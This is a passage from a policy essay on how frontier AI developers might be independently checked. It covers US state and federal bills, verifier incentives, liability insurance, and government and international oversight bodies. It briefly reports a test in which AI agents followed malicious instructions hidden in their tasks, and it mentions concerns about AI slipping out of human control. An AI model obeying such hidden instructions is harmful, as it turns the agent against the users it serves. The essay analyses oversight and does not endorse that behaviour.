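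Protecting verified developers from lawsuits encourages them to take part, but it also gives them more reason to seek a lenient verifier. If the protection saved a developer $50 million a year, the developer could afford to pay such a verifier far more than an honest assessment costs. Victims would then be worse off than with no verification, because they would have lost the right to sue without gaining any safety.

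### What the states have passed

California's SB 813 would originally have given civil immunity for harm caused by a certified AI model (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Legislators removed the immunity, and the governor signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026.

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating verifiers. No company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a judge or jury can consider it but still find against the company. Each verifier must report yearly on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the audits.

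Under a companion bill, AB 1405, auditors would enrol with the same agency, and members of the public could report misconduct. The agency expected this to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The March 2026 version, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, also banned conflicts of interest.

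Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor. The annual audits start on 1 January 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts the threshold at more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, campaigners wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law kept it.

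The table compares these measures with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that has two levels of checking.

| Measure | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | The company, if it wants an audit | The company may, at market rates | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | No penalty, but the audit can be evidence in a lawsuit |
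| California AB 1405 (March 2026 version) | Left to other laws | Left to other laws | Whatever another state law requires | The public can report a bad auditor |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | The developer | Presumably the developer | Whether the developer meets the law's requirements for safety frameworks | The attorney general can enforce the law |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The developer | The developer may | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
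| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Not stated | Whether the developer's safeguards are adequate | A written response, and possible suspension if the danger is imminent |

In every row where the measure specifies who chooses the auditor, the client does. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's rules for large developers forbid fees that depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying a bonus for a pass, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

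The Illinois audit also has a narrow purpose. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as a check on whether a developer complies with the law's framework requirements, so a developer could pass it and still have a dangerous model.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would apply the strictest checks to developers that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were good enough, including those for models that only its own staff use.

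The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives verifiers fairly strong rights. They can demand unredacted records and interview staff. At least every six months, they send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate changes before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to say how it will address any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report.

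The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose a model would bring $60 billion of benefits but could cause a $1 trillion disaster. It passes if the chance of disaster is 5%, for an expected loss of $50 billion, but fails if the chance is 7%, for an expected loss of $70 billion. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI disaster precisely enough to tell 5% from 7%, and the benefits are also a guess, so a verifier that wanted to please a client could usually find a defensible reason to pass the model.

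The bill doesn't appear to fine a developer simply because a verifier finds its safeguards inadequate. A developer could be fined for breaking its own framework, withholding records or failing to respond to the report, but it could apparently respond that it disagrees and carry on. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model, and ignoring the order could cost the developer $10 million a day. If the danger is serious but less urgent, a failing report would mostly bring the developer bad publicity.

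A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would reward verifiers for reporting problems in writing, but it might also encourage them to list many minor warnings, since a verifier that has made 200 recommendations is more likely to have mentioned whatever goes wrong.

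The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This protection could persuade cautious organisations to apply, because a single claim might otherwise bankrupt them, but it also means a careless verifier would risk little more than its licence.

King supports the bill but points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research before it had any revenue, and so escape the strictest checks. He suggests that passing either the revenue or the spending threshold should be enough to trigger them.

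The bill could also replace the Illinois audits before they begin, if Congress passes it. Trahan's office expects it to federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. The Democrats then won both chambers, and the shape of Congress's work on AI was still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters may have to reintroduce this one.

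### When does it pay to be lenient?

Competition between verifiers could lower standards, as it seems to have done among credit rating agencies, because a verifier known for passing everyone could attract more developers that want an easy assessment. King expects the opposite because he thinks verifiers will build up track records and developers will avoid those known to be slow or incompetent. But developers that avoid those verifiers could still prefer a lenient one.

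The threat of losing a licence should keep verifiers strict if it is large enough. Suppose a verifier would gain $5 million by going easy on an important client, and its licence is worth $40 million in future profits. On average, leniency would lose the verifier money only if the chance of losing the licence were above 12.5%, because 12.5% of $40 million is $5 million.

Disasters alone are unlikely to make the chance that high. If a lenient assessment had a 5% chance of leading to a visible failure, and the government revoked the licence after half of such failures, the verifier would have a 2.5% chance of losing it. The expected cost would be $1 million, so the verifier would still gain $4 million by being lenient.

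The government could also revoke verifiers' licenses too rarely because it lacked staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the office in charge of licensing would be "underpowered". Verifiers would probably have far more experts than the office that judged them.

Having many verifiers creates another problem, because competition lowers profits and makes each licence less valuable. If the licence in the example were worth $20 million, the chance of losing it would have to exceed 25%. In 1990, the economist Michael Keeley found a similar pattern in American banking. As competition reduced the value of a bank's charter (its licence to operate), banks took more risks.

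When there are only a few verifiers, each licence is valuable, but the government may be afraid to revoke one. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large accounting firms remained. When prosecutors caught one of them, KPMG, selling illegal tax shelters, they settled for $456 million in 2005 instead of putting the firm on trial. Many people thought they did so partly because they feared leaving only three large firms. AI may have even fewer qualified verifiers at first.

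### Which remedies would help?

Re-checks make officials more likely to detect leniency. If officials re-checked 20% of assessments, caught 80% of the lenient ones among them and always revoked the licence, a lenient verifier would have a 16% chance of losing its licence, enough to deter it in the example. If officials revoked the licence only half the time, the chance would fall to 8%, too low to deter it.

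The FRONTIER Act lets officials order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, which provides the basis for a re-checking system. But the Act may let the developer choose who does the extra assessment. Officials would also need to allow for honest disagreement. If two careful verifiers disagree in one case out of five, an honest verifier that goes through five re-checks has a 67% chance of at least one mismatch. Officials couldn't fairly revoke a verifier's licence over that, so they would have to look for a pattern of errors that favoured its clients.

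Random assignment reduces the gain from leniency, because a verifier can't win clients by being lenient if clients don't choose their verifier. If the remaining gain were $500,000, perhaps because staff hoped for jobs with the developer, a 1.25% chance of losing the licence would outweigh it. Random assignment looks like the most powerful remedy, and Gujarat's pollution auditors became far more truthful under a system that included it.

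However, random assignment removes the competition for clients that was supposed to make verifiers improve. The government could keep some competition by giving more assignments to verifiers that did well in re-checks, so that they would compete to satisfy the government instead of the developers. Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act provides for this.

Pooled fees would stop a developer from underpaying a strict verifier. But if developers still chose their verifiers, the most lenient one would get the most work and collect the most from the pool, so pooled fees do little without random assignment. Fathom reports that Anthropic wants both pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, which is better than either alone.

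Rotation limits how much a verifier can earn from one client. If the $5 million gain came from five years of work at $1 million a year, a two-year limit would reduce it to $2 million, and a 5% chance of losing the licence would outweigh the gain. But each new verifier would need months to learn a developer's systems. Gujarat's auditors had a three-year limit under the old system, but false reports were still common.

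Publishing results would let outsiders look for verifiers that pass everyone, but this works better in an industry with many clients. If six developers each received two reports a year from four verifiers, a typical verifier would produce three a year. Readers could learn very little from three passes, since all three developers may have deserved them. Publishing the methods would be more useful, because other experts could find weaknesses straight away.

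A government could also require each verifier to pay a deposit, which it would lose along with its licence. A $60 million deposit would raise the total at stake to $100 million and lower the necessary chance of punishment from 12.5% to 5%. But a charity such as METR probably couldn't afford the deposit, so this remedy might exclude some of the most independent evaluators.

### Could verifiers settle a dispute between rivals?

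Licensed verifiers would be better placed than competitors to examine both sides' models, but their results would be harder to compare if each used its own tests. Suppose Developer A's verifier finds that A's safeguards stop 95% of attacks, and B's verifier reports 90% for B. The difference might come from the attacks each verifier used. If A accused B of weaker protection, each company could cite a favourable report from a licensed expert, and the dispute would continue between the verifiers.

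The licensing office could give the dispute to a verifier that works for neither company and have it run the same tests on both. The FRONTIER Act's extra assessments might allow this, since officials can use them to validate earlier findings. But the bill doesn't mention disputes between developers, and officials could decline to get involved.

### Putting an insurer's money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. An insurer would examine a developer before agreeing to pay for harm the developer caused, and a careful developer could expect a lower premium.

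Suppose an insurer sells a developer a $500 million policy and thinks there is a 1% chance each year that it will have to pay in full. Its expected cost is $5 million a year, so it might charge $6 million. If it has judged the developer too leniently and the true chance is 3%, its expected cost is $15 million and it will lose $9 million a year on average. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would not bear such losses for being too lenient.

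The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, and would probably pick the cheapest, so the business would go to whichever insurer most underestimates the danger. The mistake might not show for a long time. With a 3% chance of disaster each year, the insurer has about a 74% chance of getting through ten years without a claim, and by then the people who set the price may have collected their bonuses and left.

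Before the 2008 financial crisis, the insurance company AIG guaranteed mortgage securities that it thought were very unlikely to fail. The US government eventually committed about $182 billion to rescue it. AIG badly misjudged the risk even though its own money was at stake, so a financial stake doesn't guarantee good judgement.

### Boilers and electrical goods

Supporters of insurance can point to two American successes. Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century, and in 1865 an explosion aboard the steamboat *Sultana* killed well over 1,000 people. The following year, Connecticut businessmen and engineers founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected and insured its customers' boilers. If an inspector found a corroded plate, both the owner and the insurer gained from repairing it.

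This wasn't enough to make all boilers safe, partly because nobody had to buy insurance. In 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a crack in a riveted joint, where inspectors could hardly have seen it. In 1907, Massachusetts wrote compulsory rules for building boilers, and ASME, the engineering society in the Hydrolevel case, later published a national code. Many states now let insurers' inspectors do the inspections required by law.

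Insurers aren't neutral about everything. T. R. Hardin, the subcommittee chairman who drafted the misleading reply about Hydrolevel's safety device, worked for the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. The company had a strong interest in preventing explosions, but Hardin still helped one manufacturer against another.

Underwriters Laboratories, now called UL, grew out of fire insurance. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, came to Chicago in 1893 to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair. The following year he opened a testing laboratory with money from insurers, who wanted to know which electrical products were likely to start fires. The laboratory's label became familiar on products ranging from fire extinguishers to lamps.

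UL later depended on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested, so its history also supports the licensed-verifier model. Since 1988, the US workplace safety agency has recognised several competing laboratories, and manufacturers choose which one to hire. Most experts seem to regard the system as reasonably successful. But the laboratories test to published standards, visit factories without warning, and can tell fairly quickly whether a lamp overheats. A rival laboratory can buy the same lamp and repeat the test. AI verifiers would start without most of these advantages.

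### The limits of insurance

The most obvious difference between insuring boilers and insuring AI developers is the amount of data. An insurer that covered 100,000 boilers and saw 100 explosions a year could estimate the risk quite accurately. If six AI developers had operated for five years without a catastrophe, that record would be consistent with a yearly chance of almost zero for each developer, but also with a chance of about 9.5%. A fair annual premium for a $1 billion policy could be anywhere from almost nothing to $95 million.

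Insurers cover some unusual risks, such as satellite launches, and reports of near misses could help them cover AI. They could also check a developer's security and monitoring without knowing the exact chance of a disaster, but they might choose not to. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, argues that insurers often find it easier to protect themselves through prices and exclusions than to make their customers safer.

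The largest losses would also exceed what any insurer could pay. American property and liability insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion in capital beyond what they expect to need for claims. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI model helped someone cause a worse pandemic, the insurers would go bankrupt and most victims would receive nothing.

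An insurer therefore has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. A safeguard that removes a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster would be worth $1 billion to society, but it would save an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion only $1 million on average. The insurer would not insist on the safeguard if it cost the developer $20 million, even though society would gain fifty times that amount.

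Nuclear power has a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large American reactor must have about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner contributes, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives the owners a financial reason to watch each other. But the law doesn't require them to pay more than that, so the public would bear any further costs unless Congress acted.

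The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a different approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. The company would then pay for extreme risks before a catastrophe left it unable to pay. But courts would have to estimate how close each accident had come to disaster, and experts would dispute those estimates.

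Insurance also covers only harm that someone can successfully sue over. Victims may not know whose model harmed them, and no court would award damages against a developer for speeding up the whole industry. Verifiers can examine these problems without waiting for an injured person to sue.

Insurers also usually keep their inspections confidential, so the public would see at most the premium. A law could require developers to publish their premiums and the main terms of their policies. A sharp rise in a developer's premium would then be a warning, though it might also mean that insurers had lost money elsewhere.

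### What insurers cover and exclude

Compulsory insurance also needs willing insurers, and several were moving to exclude AI claims in 2025 and early 2026. Verisk writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026, it introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI, which produces text and images. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, had drafted a broader exclusion. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet.

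Other companies do insure AI. Munich Re, a German insurer that now owns Hartford Steam Boiler, has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers that cover losses when an AI product makes mistakes or performs worse than promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance, much as early boiler insurers combined inspection with cover.

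These products are mainly for businesses that use or sell AI tools, and a typical claim might involve a chatbot that promised a customer the wrong discount. They could make everyday AI more reliable, but they don't cover the disasters that frontier safety policies are meant to prevent.

Frontier developers have found it hard to buy enough insurance even for their ordinary legal risks. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered using investors' money to settle claims, and that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks. That amount is less than a third of the minimum damage that counts as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act.

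If no insurer offered $1 billion of catastrophe cover, a law requiring it might stop frontier development. Some people would welcome that result, but legislators should choose it deliberately. If they wanted development to continue, the government would have to share the losses, and it would need its own way of judging the risk. After American insurers withdrew much of their terrorism cover following the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed in 2002 to pay part of the largest claims.

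## Could governments or an international body do the job?

A government that shared insurers' losses would need to judge the danger for itself, and it could get evidence that insurers and invited evaluators can't, because it can order a company to hand over records. It can also keep a model off the market. But the British and American bodies that test frontier models have neither power, and a government with an AI industry has a stake in how well that industry does.

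### What only a state can do

Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research see only what a developer agrees to show them. A legislature can require all developers to show an inspector everything relevant, including companies such as Meta and SpaceXAI, even if they would never join a private authority. A regulator with the right powers can also block a release, while an invited evaluator can only object in public.

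Governments can punish lies too. In the United States, a manager who knowingly lies to a federal agency about something important can go to prison for up to five years. The same lie to METR would normally carry no such penalty. Fear of prosecution might stop managers from explaining away warnings, but it wouldn't reveal dangers a developer's tests missed, so a government would still need skilled testers.

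Some tests require classified information. A private evaluator, for example, can't easily check whether a chatbot's account of warhead design is correct. Anthropic has worked on detecting dangerous nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons.

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models showed how fast a state can act. The order barred only foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, according to the partisan website Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

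*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that the government lifted the restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. It cites two legal scholars who consider this style of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. Outsiders also learn little about safety from informal talks, because the talks produce no published standard that the models first failed and then met.

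### Three public bodies

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is probably the strongest government testing team. It has more than 100 technical staff and had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. It has tested many leading models before release, but only because their developers agreed.

CAISI, its American counterpart, is a smaller centre within the Commerce Department and also relies on agreements. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would make a CAISI test compulsory before release. Under the framework, CAISI still couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline.

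Suppose three models arrived every month and CAISI could test two. With the deadline, a third would reach the public without a finished test, while without it, 12 would be waiting after a year. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. But it also thinks government testing could be faster than building a new market of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

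The European Commission's AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | None | None | The Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine it |
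| Access | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand documents and access to the model, including source code |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Much smaller, by most accounts | More than 125 in 2025, but only some work on frontier models |
| Publication | Research and some test results | Some test results, including reports on Chinese models | Must protect companies' confidential information |

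The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers and refused access as well as for unsafe practices. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion could face a fine of $1.2 billion. If ignoring a rule would earn it an extra $500 million, the fine alone would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying in full was above about 42%. Losing the European market would usually be a more serious threat.

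The Act mostly covers models that reach the EU market, so a model that a company in California uses only for its own research could largely fall outside it.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. SpaceXAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

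The code requires independent outsiders to test the most powerful models, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The developer chooses the evaluator and makes the initial decision about whether an exception applies. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model, so the Office can disagree, but it may not receive the report until about the time of release.

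As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined a frontier developer or ordered a model off the market under the Act. But four months is a short time for the Commission, which opened a case against the social network X under another digital law in December 2023 and took two years to fine it. The Office may also be asking developers for information in private, so outsiders can't tell how much it is doing.

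### The White House Accord

In the United States, the federal government chose promises over powers. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promised to:

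- monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and make sure they don't hack into systems
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator check it too
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The Accord includes Meta, which might not join the planned Standards Authority. But the companies pick their own auditors. OpenAI, for example, chose the four evaluators in its November agreements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

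Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text is only 308 words. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that it was "no substitute for hard law" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation*, 2026).

A signatory might still get into legal trouble if it lied about keeping its promises. The Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that broke public promises about privacy, and it could treat a false claim about an audit the same way. But the promises are so general that a company could hire a friendly consultant for a week and truthfully say it had worked with an outside evaluator.

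The administration had seemed to be moving toward a government role in checking AI models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a June order that set up voluntary government checks of frontier models before release. As worded, the Accord leaves the checking to the companies, though it says "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law later.

### What Amodei and OpenAI asked for

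On 30 November, Dario Amodei asked for something much stronger. He had already said in June that the government should block or reverse the release of unsafe models, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His new essay would extend this power to training and to use inside the company. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describe five elements:

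- Developers would assess the risks before they trained a frontier model or used it internally, and would disclose serious incidents to the public.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control dangers, and the government could stop a model whose risk was unacceptable.
- Every developer would have embedded evaluators with employee-like access.
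- A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Developers would have to meet set safety thresholds before going further.

The waiting period would probably slow development, but less than it might seem, because staff could keep working with the previous model. Suppose a developer produces a new generation every 120 days by using each model immediately to develop the next. If all work stopped during a 90-day wait, the cycle would take 210 days, cutting output from about three generations a year to fewer than two. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that nothing Amodei proposed would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

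Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than Amodei's essay. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI liked many of the essay's proposals, but said the only federal bill the company had promoted would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now says that states should be largely free to adopt stronger protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the five principles as a minimum that other laws could add to. Bullock suggested writing a bill that matches the essay and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. This would be a good test, since the company would risk more by supporting a strict bill that might pass than by publishing an essay.

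On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own memo, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it became far more capable than people. They want shared limits on how far AI can surpass humans, and they want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports their complaint that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A neutral body with access to every developer could give OpenAI that information.

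OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance scores about 10, and lower scores are better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between developers and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

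A public body could make the comparison fairer by scoring every model on the same unpublished texts, but the scores would still not measure the gains from reasoning. The memo also does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

### Would the regulator serve the companies?

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who objected to the fixed costs of Amodei's proposals, called the proposals "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan. He had been making related arguments for months. In August, he called the plan for a FINRA-style body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). In September, he told Amodei and Altman that they could slow down without anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him as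 adding that they should stop pretending that METR was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff.

Sacks's worry about queues is reasonable, as the CAISI example shows. An understaffed agency either holds up models or lets some through untested. But this is mainly a reason to give the agency enough staff. Sacks is wrong to imply that voluntary slowdowns would do the same job, because Amodei and Altman can slow only their own companies, not Google, Meta or each other's.

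Regulatory capture has a precedent in the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier, one of the large airlines that flew the main routes (Townhall, *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). But the board decided whether the market needed another airline and what airlines could charge, while the FAA judged safety separately. Many new airlines started after Congress took away the board's economic powers in 1978. An AI regulator would probably be harder to capture in this way if it could judge only whether a model was safe, not whether the market needed it.

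Size thresholds would spare most start-ups, but Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates worry about small models too, because users can download them and remove their guardrails.

Some critics who want stricter rules also expect capture. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, think nobody yet knows how to tell reliably whether a future model will be dangerous. Common Dreams quotes them as warning that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is probably the more serious version of the objection, because the public might not notice that a certificate meant very little, whereas start-ups would notice if a regulator shut them out.

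Regulators that lack expertise are easier to capture. In a debate in *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026), Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, said AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security replied that governments often know too little about AI even to ask the right questions. Both have a point. Even a regulator that set the pass mark itself would need enough experts on staff to notice when a developer's advice was self-serving.

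### Is the government neutral?

Regulators can also be biased for reasons other than company lobbying. The US government, for example, is a major customer of AI developers, and in 2026 it had a serious dispute with one of them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials with power over it (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

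In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, though it said it had no intention of using it for either of these.

On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Defense Department's classified networks.

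Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The government was entitled to choose another supplier, and it could reasonably argue that a contractor shouldn't decide how the military uses its tools. But in March it was in court against Anthropic and had just signed a deal with OpenAI. If the two companies had asked it then to decide whose safeguards were better, a finding for OpenAI might have been correct, but Anthropic's customers would have had little reason to believe it.

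Governments also compete with each other. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The tests may well have been sound, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to declare that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese reader could discount the report because it came from a rival government, just as Americans would discount a Chinese report on Claude.

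Officials can have private interests too. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had kept hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. He denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers.

Governments outside the United States also have conflicts of interest. Britain has signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to explore using their models in public services, and the EU's AI Office is supposed to promote European AI as well as police it. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, partly because the public no longer trusted it to do both. Congress could likewise keep an AI safety agency separate from the departments that buy AI and promote its export.

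Sacks fears that future officials would use model approvals to censor what AI can say. He was predicting what Democrats would do, but the disputes over military contracts and foreign users took place under a Republican president. Neither party therefore has much reason to trust the other with unlimited power to block models. A law could reduce the danger by listing the permitted grounds for blocking a model, requiring written reasons and allowing appeals. Freedom Bunker reported that senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let developers challenge a blocked release in federal court. Judges can correct a biased decision fairly well if the agency had to state its reasons, but a ruling may take months.

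### Who could be neutral between countries?

An American agency couldn't settle a dispute between Anthropic and Alibaba to China's satisfaction, even if it were independent of the White House. Governments have started to talk about shared rules. In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU issued a joint statement on AI, but it is a political declaration and gives nobody the right to inspect a developer. Amodei welcomed a hotline that the White House is setting up with China for reporting AI incidents. British prime minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Demis Hassabis supports such a pact.

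The easiest body to create would be a consortium of evaluators, because one already partly exists. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of government AI institutes, which has run joint tests. If testers from Singapore, Kenya and Canada ran the same test on an American model and got the same result, a sceptic in another country couldn't easily dismiss it as American propaganda. But China isn't a member. The network also has no powers of its own, so its members depend on the access that developers or national laws give them.

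The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much stronger rights, and OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world might eventually need something similar for superintelligence. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections. Inspectors measure nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and take samples. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

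An international AI agency would have a harder job than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because nuclear material is easier to count than dangerous capabilities. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but nobody can define a similar quantity of AI. A thief could also copy a model onto a few hard drives. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide, and perhaps check what the chips were doing. They would then know that a country had trained a large model, but not whether the model was safe.

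An even bigger problem is that the treaty doesn't require the United States, China or the other three recognised nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. The United States and China also lead in AI, so an AI agency with the same exemptions would miss the developers that matter most. Inspections can also fail in countries that aren't exempt. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly.

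A group of middle powers could act without the United States or China by making audits a condition of access to its markets. The American effort to inspect Chinese audit firms is an encouraging precedent. China had long refused to let the PCAOB, the American board that oversees auditors, inspect these firms. In 2020, Congress threatened to remove foreign companies from American stock exchanges if the board couldn't inspect their auditors. With about 200 Chinese companies at risk, China allowed inspections in 2022. The board found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it examined at two firms.

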